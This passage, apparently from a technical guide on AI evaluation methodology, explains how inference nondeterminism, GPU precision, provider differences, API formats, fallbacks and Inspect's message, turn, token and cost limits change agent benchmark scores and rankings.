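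These modes can slow a server down. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels, then recomputes short stretches in a fixed order and goes back if a token differs. This saves time when few requests need determinism, but in a benchmark run all of them do, and *CoRun* (2026) found LLM-42 slower than batch-invariant kernels in that case.

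Deterministic modes also work better for some models than for others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) computed logits for the same text under different conditions and checked whether every bit matched. This table shows how many pairs matched when all the programs used the same attention software, FlashAttention 3.

| Server and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, batch varied | Llama 3.1 8B, cache reused | Gemma 3 4B, batch varied | Gemma 3 4B, cache reused |
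|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 of 296 | 3 of 14 | 70 of 296 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 14 of 14 | 193 of 296 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, default | 156 of 296 | 4 of 14 | 81 of 296 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 of 296 | 14 of 14 | 206 of 296 | 10 of 14 |

The cache columns matter for agents because an agent resends the whole conversation at every turn. The server either reuses stored results for the earlier part or recomputes them, depending on how much memory is free. Reusing and recomputing can give different logits even at the same batch size.

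A mismatch in the logits changes the text only if it changes which token is chosen, so answers would differ less often than the table suggests. The mismatches are still a reason for a team to test a deterministic mode on the model it plans to evaluate. Qin and colleagues' server, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

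### Different GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels make a score easier to repeat on one type of machine. A team with different GPUs may still get a different score, because kernels often add numbers in a different order on each type of GPU.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, which combined GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (2 or 4) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 (also 16-bit, but slightly more precise) and FP32 (32-bit). The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations, with accuracy in percentage points. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

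| Model | AIME'24 accuracy, BF16 | AIME'24 accuracy, FP32 | MATH500 accuracy, BF16 | MATH500 accuracy, FP32 | AIME'24 output length in tokens, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 119 |

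Yuan and colleagues summarise the largest figure, 9.15 points on AIME'24, as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". It is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been larger. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. The same model's scores varied by about one point on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. This gives them more chances to reach a near-tie between tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that the models' top two tokens were often very close in probability. Output length also varies, so under a token cap the same model may finish in one configuration and run out of tokens in another.

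FP32 removed nearly all the variation. For the DeepSeek-Qwen model on MATH500, the texts diverged between configurations on over 90% of problems in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32. However, FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and the texts diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

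### Why more precision helps but does not guarantee identical text

A token flips when rounding shifts the gap between the two leading logits by more than the gap itself. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured both quantities on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. At about 1% of positions, the gap was below 0.1, which means that the leading token was at most about 1.1 times as probable as the next. In BF16, changing the GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.063. Since only one direction of shift can flip the token, the chance p of a flip at each position, and the chance that a text of L tokens diverges somewhere, are roughly:

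p = ½ × P(gap < shift)

chance of divergence = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With a typical shift and a typical share of near-ties, p is about 0.3% per token. An answer of 100 tokens then diverges about a quarter of the time, and one of 500 tokens nearly 80% of the time. Cooper and colleagues found that predictions of this kind were typically about 1.5 times the divergence they measured. With BF16, they measured divergence on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

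LayerCast reduced the typical shift to a few hundred-thousandths, which made flips very rare but did not eliminate them. The number of near-ties falls only in proportion to the size of the shift, so ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many flips.

Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, instead makes every GPU add numbers in the same order in the model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic. Its kernels avoid the GPU's specialised matrix units, whose internal rounding differs between generations, and do not tune themselves to the machine. The layers' outputs were identical to the last bit on all three GPU types. Complete answers were identical in eleven of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace, changed one token in the response to one problem but not the final answer. ReproFuse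 also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single NVIDIA GPU, so they do not show that the method works for frontier models, which run on many GPUs at once.

Some variation that looks like hardware noise comes from the date in the prompt. Llama 3.2's chat template, the text that wraps each prompt, inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that the prompts changed when a run continued past midnight, which alone produced up to 37.6% divergence in a setup that otherwise had none. They solved this by keeping the date constant. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that the date affected Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, more than batch size, precision or GPU type did. It therefore makes sense to check the date in the prompt before buying matching GPUs to reproduce a score.

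### Noise or bias

There is no obvious reason why rounding errors would systematically raise or lower benchmark scores, and the evidence so far is consistent with noise. When Cooper and colleagues replaced LayerCast's kernels with their own, Qwen3-4B's scores on two mathematics benchmarks did not change, while Llama-3.2-3B's changed by one or two problems on each. Both systems calculate in FP32, though, so this comparison cannot rule out a small bias from BF16.

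The noise is also small on large benchmarks. In *Dating the Model*, the standard deviation of accuracy across batch sizes was 0.61% of average accuracy, or about 0.4 points for a model that scores 65%.

A deterministic server can still make this noise look like a stable result. Suppose a model is nearly tied between a right and a wrong answer on several AIME problems, and one team's GPUs happen to tip most of them toward the right answer. At temperature 0 with batch-invariant kernels, the team gets the same high score every time. A second team with different GPUs gets a lower score, just as consistently. Neither team can reproduce the other's score, and neither would discover the problem by repeating its own run.

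### Temperatures above zero

A fixed seed does not stop rounding differences from changing the output either. Suppose the server draws the random number 0.46 and picks "know" if that number is below the token's probability. If rounding changes the probability from 0.47 to 0.45, the server picks a different token.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much these probabilities move. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts, on three NVIDIA GPUs and one from Huawei. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. This follows from the formula that converts logits to probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is:

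p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ are the logits. If their difference shifts by 0.06, a probability of 50% moves by about 1.5 points, but a probability of 99% moves by only 0.06 points. The variation was similar for all the models, including Gemma 3 versions from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Models that are usually confident, or that write short answers, should therefore be less affected.

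Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Until someone explains this disagreement, a team can't assume that either larger or smaller batches will reduce variation.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect on text generated at temperatures above 0 is likely to be substantial. That is plausible for any single text, but they did not measure benchmark scores. If the shifts raise scores as often as they lower them, they should largely cancel out in an average over many attempts.

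Yuan and colleagues measured scores at a temperature of 0.7 in six configurations. With 16 attempts per problem, the DeepSeek-Qwen model's average AIME'24 score had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 attempts, it was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this variation to limited precision, but random sampling could explain it just as well. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems would have a standard deviation from sampling alone of 2.3 points with 16 attempts and 1.1 with 64. Once two outputs diverge, the remaining random numbers apply to different text, so changing the GPU has much the same effect as changing the seed.

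Rounding therefore probably adds little to the uncertainty for a team that already averages many attempts. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging many attempts when a team has the resources, and reporting the average score, average length and error bars. For a single run at temperature 0, they recommend FP32. Users of a commercial API usually cannot choose the precision or the kernels, so repeated attempts are their only practical option.

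### The same open model from different providers

Larger differences can arise when companies serve the same open model with different software and settings. Epoch AI tested this by running GPQA Diamond on five open models through many providers, with everything else unchanged, and averaging four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts. It found several causes:

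- Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.
- Some returned empty or truncated answers before reaching the token cap.
- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras applied lower token caps than they advertised, which also cut answers short.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort.
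- A few answers exceeded the ten-minute timeout or repeated the same text until they reached the cap.

These faults cause systematic errors. Truncation cuts off the longest answers, which are often to the hardest questions, and it lowers the score in every run. Averaging more runs would make the score more precise but would not correct it. Epoch AI could not test gpt-oss 120B on some providers because the model needs more than 32,000 tokens per answer on this benchmark and those providers had lower caps.

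The experiment probably shows larger differences than a careful evaluator would report. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong, which it normally does not do for its published scores. Some of the gaps therefore reflect how reliable a provider was that day rather than the quality of its answers.

Providers did noticeably worse with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. This is a problem for independent evaluators, who want to publish scores soon after a release, when the serving software has the most bugs. Running the benchmark through the developer's own API gives a reference score, but Epoch AI notes that these APIs often have weaker data protection, so they are a poor choice for private test questions.

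*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers also differ in context window and speed. Speed matters when an attempt has a time limit, and the developer's own service is not always the fastest.

### API formats

The request format can also change the score. Most providers accept OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, so a harness can use the same code for many models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses format. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a gain of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, from its own format.

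These are the developers' own figures, and both companies have an interest in evaluators using their formats. A gain from using them is still plausible. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic, for example, supports only some of its features through the OpenAI-compatible route. In an agent benchmark, a likely cause is that the common format drops the model's reasoning between turns, so the model must work out its plan again after every tool call. That would explain why a customer-service test with many turns could show a large gain.

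Using the same format for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the format may support all of one model's features but not another's. If each model uses its developer's format, the comparison better reflects what the models can do, but there is more harness code to maintain and each code path can have its own bugs.

### Requested and served models

A harness records the name of the model it requested, but a different version may have served the request. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's providers for a single open model can differ in precision, from 16 bits down to 4, and in price, by up to thirtyfold. If the first provider fails, a fallback can send the request to another one. On a question-answering benchmark, the published score is then an average of the services' scores, weighted by their share of requests. If 80% of requests go to a service that scores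 75% and the rest go to one that scores 60%, the published score is 72%.

An agent is more exposed to fallbacks because it makes many requests. If each request has an independent 5% chance of going to a fallback, a 40-turn attempt has an 87% chance of at least one. Fallbacks also tend to be more common when the main provider is overloaded, so their rate may change with the time of day and the harness's own concurrency.

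Teams can prevent this by choosing one provider and turning fallbacks off, and they can also check which model is answering. *Forty Questions* did both for 104 services offering 14 open models. It asked each service 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each, and compared the answers with profiles of 94 known models and with same-day answers from other providers of the same model. The audit cost $7.20, so even a small team could run such a check before an expensive benchmark.

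Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no copy to compare against. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as chat products with the closest matching models in the companies' APIs. It matched the models by name and documentation because the companies generally don't reveal which exact version produced a given chat response. A score measured in a chat window therefore can't confirm or refute one measured through the API, even if both products have the same name.

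## Message, turn, token and cost limits: what each one counts

Two teams using the same model through the same provider may still let it do different amounts of work. An agent that cannot solve a task often keeps trying, so harnesses cap how much it may do. Besides the clock and working limits, Inspect can limit an attempt's messages, turns, tokens and cost. The UK AI Security Institute gives these rules for the four limits (November 2026).

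| Setting | What it counts | When Inspect checks it |
|---|---|---|
| `message_limit` | all messages in a conversation, including instructions, model replies and tool outputs | before each model call (stops if the count has reached the limit) and whenever the conversation changes (stops if the count exceeds it) |
| `turn_limit` | model replies | when it records a completed reply |
| `token_limit` | all tokens the model reads and writes, or only those it writes, or a weighted mix | at each model call |
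| `cost_limit` | dollars, calculated from token use and a list of prices | at each model call |

An attempt that reaches one of these limits nearly always scores as incorrect. But an agent that had finished a repair and not yet submitted it could still pass if the scorer tests the machine instead of reading an answer.

### An agent with 30 messages

The capture-the-flag tutorial sets a limit of 30 messages. Suppose the conversation opens with one message for the general instructions and one for the task. Each turn then adds one message for the model's reply and one for the output of each tool call.

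An agent that makes one tool call per turn adds two messages each time, so it reaches 30 messages after 14 turns and 14 calls. Inspect then stops calling the model. An agent that makes three tool calls per turn adds four messages each time and reaches 30 after 7 turns and 21 calls. It makes 50% more calls but has half as many chances to read the results and change its plan. A turn limit of 14 would allow this agent 42 calls.

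With a limit of L messages, m opening messages and c calls per turn, the number of turns is:

turns = (L − m) / (1 + c), rounded up

| Calls per turn | Turns with 30 messages | Calls with 30 messages | Calls with 14 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 42 |

The formula rounds up because Inspect allows a turn to start whenever the conversation is below the limit. With two calls per turn, there are 29 messages after nine turns, so a tenth turn can start. The model's reply is the 30th message, and the tool outputs then exceed the limit. The commands have already run by then, so any changes they made to files remain.

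If the agent must submit its answer through a tool, one of its calls is the submission, which leaves the one-call agent 13 commands. A reply without a tool call also uses two messages, because Inspect's standard agent answers it with an instruction to continue. The opening messages also count toward the limit. If a team adds five worked examples to the prompt, each with a question and an answer, the conversation starts with 12 messages and the one-call agent gets only nine turns.

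A turn limit avoids these problems and gives every model the same number of chances to react to results, but it still favours models that make many calls in a single turn.

### Tokens in a growing conversation

An agent resends the whole conversation at every turn, so a limit on all tokens counts the early messages again and again. As an example, take an agent whose first prompt has 2,000 tokens. In each turn, the model writes 500 tokens and the tool output adds 1,500. The prompts then have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 tokens and so on, and after T calls the total is:

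total tokens = 1,000 × T × (T + 1) + 500 × T

The token total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. This agent reaches 500,000 tokens on its 22nd call. A limit of one million tokens allows 31 calls, and a limit of two million allows 44. Doubling the token limit therefore gives the agent only about 40% more calls.

Inspect can also count only output tokens, which include the model's reasoning, or apply a formula such as `(input*0.1)+output`. In a formula, the input includes text that the provider has cached. With a limit of 500,000, the same agent gets very different amounts of work:

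| What the limit counts | Call that reaches the limit | Tokens the model has written |
|---|---|---|
| all tokens | 22nd | 11,000 |
| 10% of input plus all output | 68th | 34,000 |
| output only | 1,000th | 500,000 |

The last row is mostly theoretical, because a prompt of two million tokens would not fit in most context windows. Output limits are still useful for comparing how much models write, because long tool outputs do not count toward them. But they do not directly limit how much text an agent reads, and reading can account for most of the cost.

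Attempts can also use more tokens than the limit. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* describes token checks as "cooperative", meaning the code that uses the tokens must run the check. A token limit takes effect only around model calls, whereas a clock limit can interrupt an operation. In the example, 21 calls use 472,500 tokens, which is under the limit, so Inspect sends one more call and the total reaches 517,000. In a long conversation, the last call could add hundreds of thousands of tokens.

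According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), since version 0.3.277 (6 October 2026) Inspect has not sent a call if usage already equals the token or cost limit. Before version 0.3.282, it undercounted usage when one call to a provider led to several billed requests. Some agents could therefore do more work under the same limit than they can now.

The number given for a limit can be ambiguous. The examples in Inspect's documentation give "500k" as the equivalent of a limit of 1,024 × 500, which is 512,000. Publishing the exact number avoids this confusion.

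### Long replies, retries and compaction

The similarly named `max_tokens` setting caps a single reply rather than the whole attempt. With a `max_tokens` of 8,000 and a `token_limit` of 500,000, the model can write up to 8,000 tokens per reply for as long as the total allows. A reasoning model that needs 10,000 tokens to plan its next command gets cut off before it writes the command, even if it has used hardly any of its total. The agent may then lose a turn, and the same can happen on the next one. To avoid this, Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, set the cap on each reply to the highest possible value in its 2025 runs of SWE-bench.

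Inspect counts one turn for each completed request to the model, however many times it had to retry or switch to a fallback model. It also counts a turn when it reuses a stored reply from an earlier identical request, so a run with stored replies gets the same number of turns as a fresh run.

Compaction, which shortens a long conversation, affects each limit differently. If it cuts a prompt from 40,000 tokens to 4,000, the next call reads a tenth as many tokens, so the agent can take more turns before reaching a limit on total tokens. A turn limit still allows the same number of turns, but Inspect does not count the compaction request as one. Inspect's documentation gives no such exemption for tokens, so writing the summary probably counts toward the token limit. Compaction does not make room for more messages under a message limit if the scaffold keeps the full conversation and shortens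 only what the model sees, because Inspect also checks the stored conversation.

The version of Inspect can also affect when compaction happens. Until version 0.3.278 (October 2026), Inspect counted earlier reasoning twice for OpenAI's reasoning models and compacted their conversations too early.

### Nested limits and sub-agents

A scaffold can set its own limits on parts of an attempt. For tokens, turns and cost, usage counts towards every limit in force. Suppose an attempt has a limit of 500,000 tokens and the agent has used 400,000 when it starts a search with its own limit of 200,000. The search can use only 100,000 tokens before the whole attempt ends.

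Inspect checks only the innermost message limit. If an agent has a limit of 50 messages and part of its scaffold sets the limit to "none", the agent can continue past 50 while that part runs, so a team could report a message limit that its scaffold had switched off for part of the attempt. Scaffold code can also suspend the other limits, for instance while a model writes a summary. Inspect itself suspends them for models that approve tool calls or monitor the agent, so the reported cost of an attempt may exceed its cost limit.

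Message limits differ most from the other limits when an agent uses sub-agents. A sub-agent that runs as a tool has its own conversation, and Inspect applies the message limit to each conversation separately. Under a 30-message limit, a main agent that starts with two messages and makes one call per turn can delegate work 13 times before it submits. If each sub-agent works the same way, it can make up to 14 calls, for a total of 182 across the sub-agents. A turn limit of 14 on the attempt would cover the main agent and all the sub-agents together.

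The effect of exceeding a limit also depends on what the limit covers. If a sub-agent exceeds a limit on the whole attempt, the attempt ends. If the limit applies only to that sub-agent, the main agent receives a message about it and can continue. The main agent could then give the same job to a new sub-agent with a fresh allowance.

### Cost limits and the prompt cache

To calculate cost, Inspect multiplies four token counts by four prices, which the user has to supply in dollars per million tokens:

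cost = (input × p₁ + output × p₂ + cache writes × p₃ + cache reads × p₄) / 1,000,000

Here "input" means text that bypasses the provider's cache. A cache write stores part of the prompt, and a cache read reuses that part at a much lower price.

The same budget buys very different amounts of work from different models. In the example price list in Inspect's documentation, a million output tokens cost $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. If output were the only expense, a $2 limit would buy 200,000 tokens from Sonnet or four million from Luna. This can be a fair test for a buyer who wants to know what $2 achieves, but it does not give the models equal chances to solve the task. *SWE-Replay* (2026), a paper on coding agents, ignored its scaffold's cost limit so that outside prices would not affect how far the agents could explore.

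Prices also change. If a provider halves them, an agent repeating an old run with the same $2 limit gets more turns. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a public leaderboard, lets readers change the token prices and see the effect on total costs. This works for attempts that finished, but it cannot show how an attempt stopped by a cost limit would have continued.

Even with fixed prices, the cost depends on the cache. On the same price list, writing to Sonnet's cache costs $2.50 per million tokens and reading from it costs $0.10. Suppose the agent from the token example caches its whole prompt at every turn. While the cache lasts, the agent writes only the 2,000 newest tokens each turn and reads the rest. If the cache expires between turns, the agent has to write the whole prompt again.

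| | Cache always available | Cache expires before every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 40 calls | $0.56 | $4.30 |
| Call that reaches a $2 limit | 101st | 27th |

UK AISI warns that a low connection cap can cause this with Anthropic's five-minute cache. If 100 samples share 10 connections and each reply takes 40 seconds, each sample makes a call about every 400 seconds. The cache expires between calls, and the attempt may end after about a quarter as many calls as it would with the cache working.

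Cache expiry before every turn is an extreme case, and Inspect now makes it less likely. Since version 0.3.264 (September 2026), Inspect by default switches a sample to Anthropic's one-hour cache after a gap of more than five minutes. The cache could still expire before every turn if a team uses an older version or sets the cache lifetime to five minutes.

Some token limits also depend on the cache. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes separate limits of 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached tokens. With a working cache, the example agent would reach the cached limit at about its 142nd call. If the cache expired before every call, it would reach the uncached limit at its 44th. This matters little in Epoch AI's own runs, where models reach the limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

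Fallback models can change the cost too. Since version 0.3.277, Inspect has used the prices of the model that served a request, if the provider reports it. If the price list does not include that model, Inspect uses the requested model's prices and shows a warning.

### Steps in mini-SWE-agent and other tools

Many papers on coding agents report a limit in "steps". One common source of the term is mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold that gives the model only a command line. In the code that SWE-bench (2025) published, a step is one model call, and the scaffold checks the step and cost limits before each call. The leaderboard runs were limited to 250 steps and $3.

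Each reply had to contain exactly one command, although the model could join several commands into one. If the reply had the wrong format, the scaffold ran nothing, but the reply still counted as a step. Version 2 of the scaffold uses tool calls instead of reading commands from the text, and SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

A limit of 100 steps in the 2025 code corresponds to 202 messages in Inspect, if the conversation opens with two messages and every turn has one tool call. Setting Inspect's message limit to 100 would allow only 49 turns.

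The two tools can also treat unfinished work differently. In the 2025 code, the patch sent to the scorer is the output of the agent's submission command. If the agent reaches its limit before submitting, the code returns an empty result, even if the files in the sandbox already contain a correct repair. An Inspect scorer that tests the files could mark the same work as correct.

Papers that use mini-SWE-agent set widely different limits. These papers include *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), *CrossSWE* (2026), *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), *CodeClash* (2025) and *SWE-Replay*.

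| Paper | Step limit | Cost or clock limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* | 250 | 2 hours |
| *CrossSWE* | 300 | $10 |
| *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* | 120 | $5 and 40 minutes |
| *CodeClash* | 30 per round | $1 per round |
| *SWE-Replay* | 250, or 128 for Devstral Small 2 | no cost limit |

The step limit alone does not show which cap ended an attempt. In *CodeClash*, agents improving their programs over several rounds almost never reached the cost limit. With more expensive models or longer tool outputs, they could reach the $1 limit before the 30-step limit. Average costs are also hard to compare across different limits because, as SWE-bench (2025) points out, agents spend most of their money on tasks they cannot solve.

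In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, the limits apply to each "turn", meaning a whole period of work that ends when the agent submits. OpenCode, another coding agent tested in the paper, has no built-in step or cost limit, so it could take as many steps as it managed in 40 minutes, while mini-SWE-agent had to stop after 120 commands.

It also matters whether the agent knows about the limit, because two agents with 250 steps each may plan their work quite differently if only one is told. That paper added a count of used commands to each tool output because agents otherwise tended to use up the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. *ProgramBench* (2026) warns the agent when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain, and Epoch AI's standard scaffold shows the agent its remaining token budget after every turn. The prompt in the 2025 SWE-bench runs did not mention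 the step limit.

Other tools reset their counters or pause the session at a limit. Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent*, part of a toolkit for building agents, applies its limits to each invocation separately, so an agent with a 14-turn limit can take 42 turns if a scaffold invokes it three times. The toolkit checks its limits at the start of each turn, after the previous turn's tool calls have finished. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a cost cap for Anthropic's hosted agents that pauses the session and keeps its files and conversation. An operator can then raise the cap and let the agent continue, so an attempt that started with a $2 budget may finish with a larger one.

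Meridian Labs' *Mini SWE Agent* explains how to run mini-SWE-agent inside Inspect, which then handles the model calls. The scaffold's own step limit and Inspect's limits can both apply, and the agent stops at whichever it reaches first. Before version 0.3.287 of 31 October 2026, Inspect ended the whole sample when such an agent reached a limit that applied only to the agent. It now ends only the agent, and the rest of the scaffold can continue.

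## How the size of the limit changes scores and rankings

A score depends on how much work the limit allows, so it makes sense to treat it as a function of the budget. Suppose attempt i first reaches a correct answer after κᵢ tokens. With N attempts, the score at a budget of B tokens is:

S(B) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ B) / N

The same formula works for turns, dollars or hours. A published score is one point on this curve.

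If the agent may submit only once, an attempt can end with a correct answer, with a wrong answer or at the limit. A larger budget would matter only for the attempts that ended at the limit. Statisticians call these observations censored, because the team knows only that κᵢ is greater than B. The agent might have needed 5% more tokens, or might never have solved the task.

The same problem arises when people attempt the tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, pays professionals to do its tasks and records their times (METR, 2026). If someone fails after X hours, the task may take more than X hours. METR leaves failed attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for unrelated reasons, but notes that counting failures as signs of longer tasks would raise the estimates. Harnesses usually apply a harsher rule to models, counting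 every censored attempt as a failure.

### An invented example of a reversed ranking

Suppose two models each make one attempt at 100 tasks. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Budget per attempt | Solved by model A | Solved by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 40 | 28 |
| 2 million | 47 | 37 |
| 5 million | 50 | 50 |
| 10 million | 52 | 59 |
| 20 million | 53 | 66 |

A team that allows 1 million tokens finds that A leads by 12 points, while a team that allows 20 million finds that B leads by 13. Both results are correct, and each team would confirm its own by repeating the run.

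The unsolved tasks also differ. Suppose that at 20 million tokens A submitted 45 wrong answers and ran out of tokens twice, while B submitted 14 wrong answers and ran out 20 times. With an unlimited budget, A could solve at most 55 tasks and B at most 86. In general, if H(B) is the share of attempts that reached the limit without a correct answer:

S(B) ≤ score with no limit ≤ S(B) + H(B)

This holds only if the agent would have done the same work up to that point under any budget.

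### Token budgets in cybersecurity tests

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the company Irregular ran on their own private tasks. AISI allowed each attempt 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both shortened long conversations so that agents could keep working. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did.

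The success rates AISI measured rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. An attempt under AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a full evaluation requires several attempts at each of many tasks.

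The UK AI Security Institute found a similar pattern on two simulated networks that agents had to attack. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance did not level off. The institute also tested Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, which was still improving at 100 million tokens.

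The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts this horizon for the leading models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in the time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so its doubling time was more than a third shorter.

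A likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the human time for 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed. The relationship was roughly:

tokens ∝ (human time)^α, with α between 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. With a fixed token budget, agents run out first on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that only newer models could have solved. AISI notes that individual tasks vary a lot around this trend and that it has checked the trend only in these two fields.

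### Larger budgets on five public benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether larger budgets also matter outside cybersecurity. They ran three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) with the same scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the agent received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer.

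The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the largest that published evaluations typically use to the one used in the experiment. SWE-Bench Pro tests software repair, FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge in many fields, and HealthBench Hard tests medical advice.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
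|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains between models was almost as large as the average gain. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so a single task changes a model's score by more than 8 percentage points.

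Published limits for SWE-Bench Pro are in turns, so McFadyen and colleagues checked how many tokens their own agents had used by the same turn. A limit of 50 turns corresponded to about 473,000 tokens, and a limit of 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens because the conversation grows with each turn. Nearly doubling the token budget beyond 250 turns hardly helped, but this doesn't show that 50 turns are enough.

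AISI reports that performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. The table shows only a small gain on Terminal-Bench because it starts from 7.3 million tokens, which corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit of 3.3 hours. The median limit was 15 minutes, so a normal run stops most tasks much earlier. Buchanan and colleagues' runs of version 2.1 with longer time limits also suggest that the standard limits mattered.

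Some of the gains came from extra guesses. Agents could keep submitting answers, and a correct one counted even if the agent later replaced it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the agents were told whether they were right and 8.3 when they were not told. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would probably show a smaller gain.

Reversals like the one in the invented example may be uncommon between successive models from the same developer. On all the benchmarks above, newer models tended to start solving tasks at lower budgets, and on most of them they also reached higher scores at the largest budget. Their curves therefore tend to move apart rather than cross. This is weaker evidence that reversals are uncommon between models from different developers when the models differ in price and working style.

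### METR's token budgets

Very large token budgets helped less on METR's software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR gives a model six attempts at each task, within a token limit and a time limit, and then checks whether the model had enough tokens. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, but tokens beyond the first 5 million had only a modest effect.

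In a later comparison of scaffolds, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. The performance of Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code scaffold had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the estimated time horizon barely changed.

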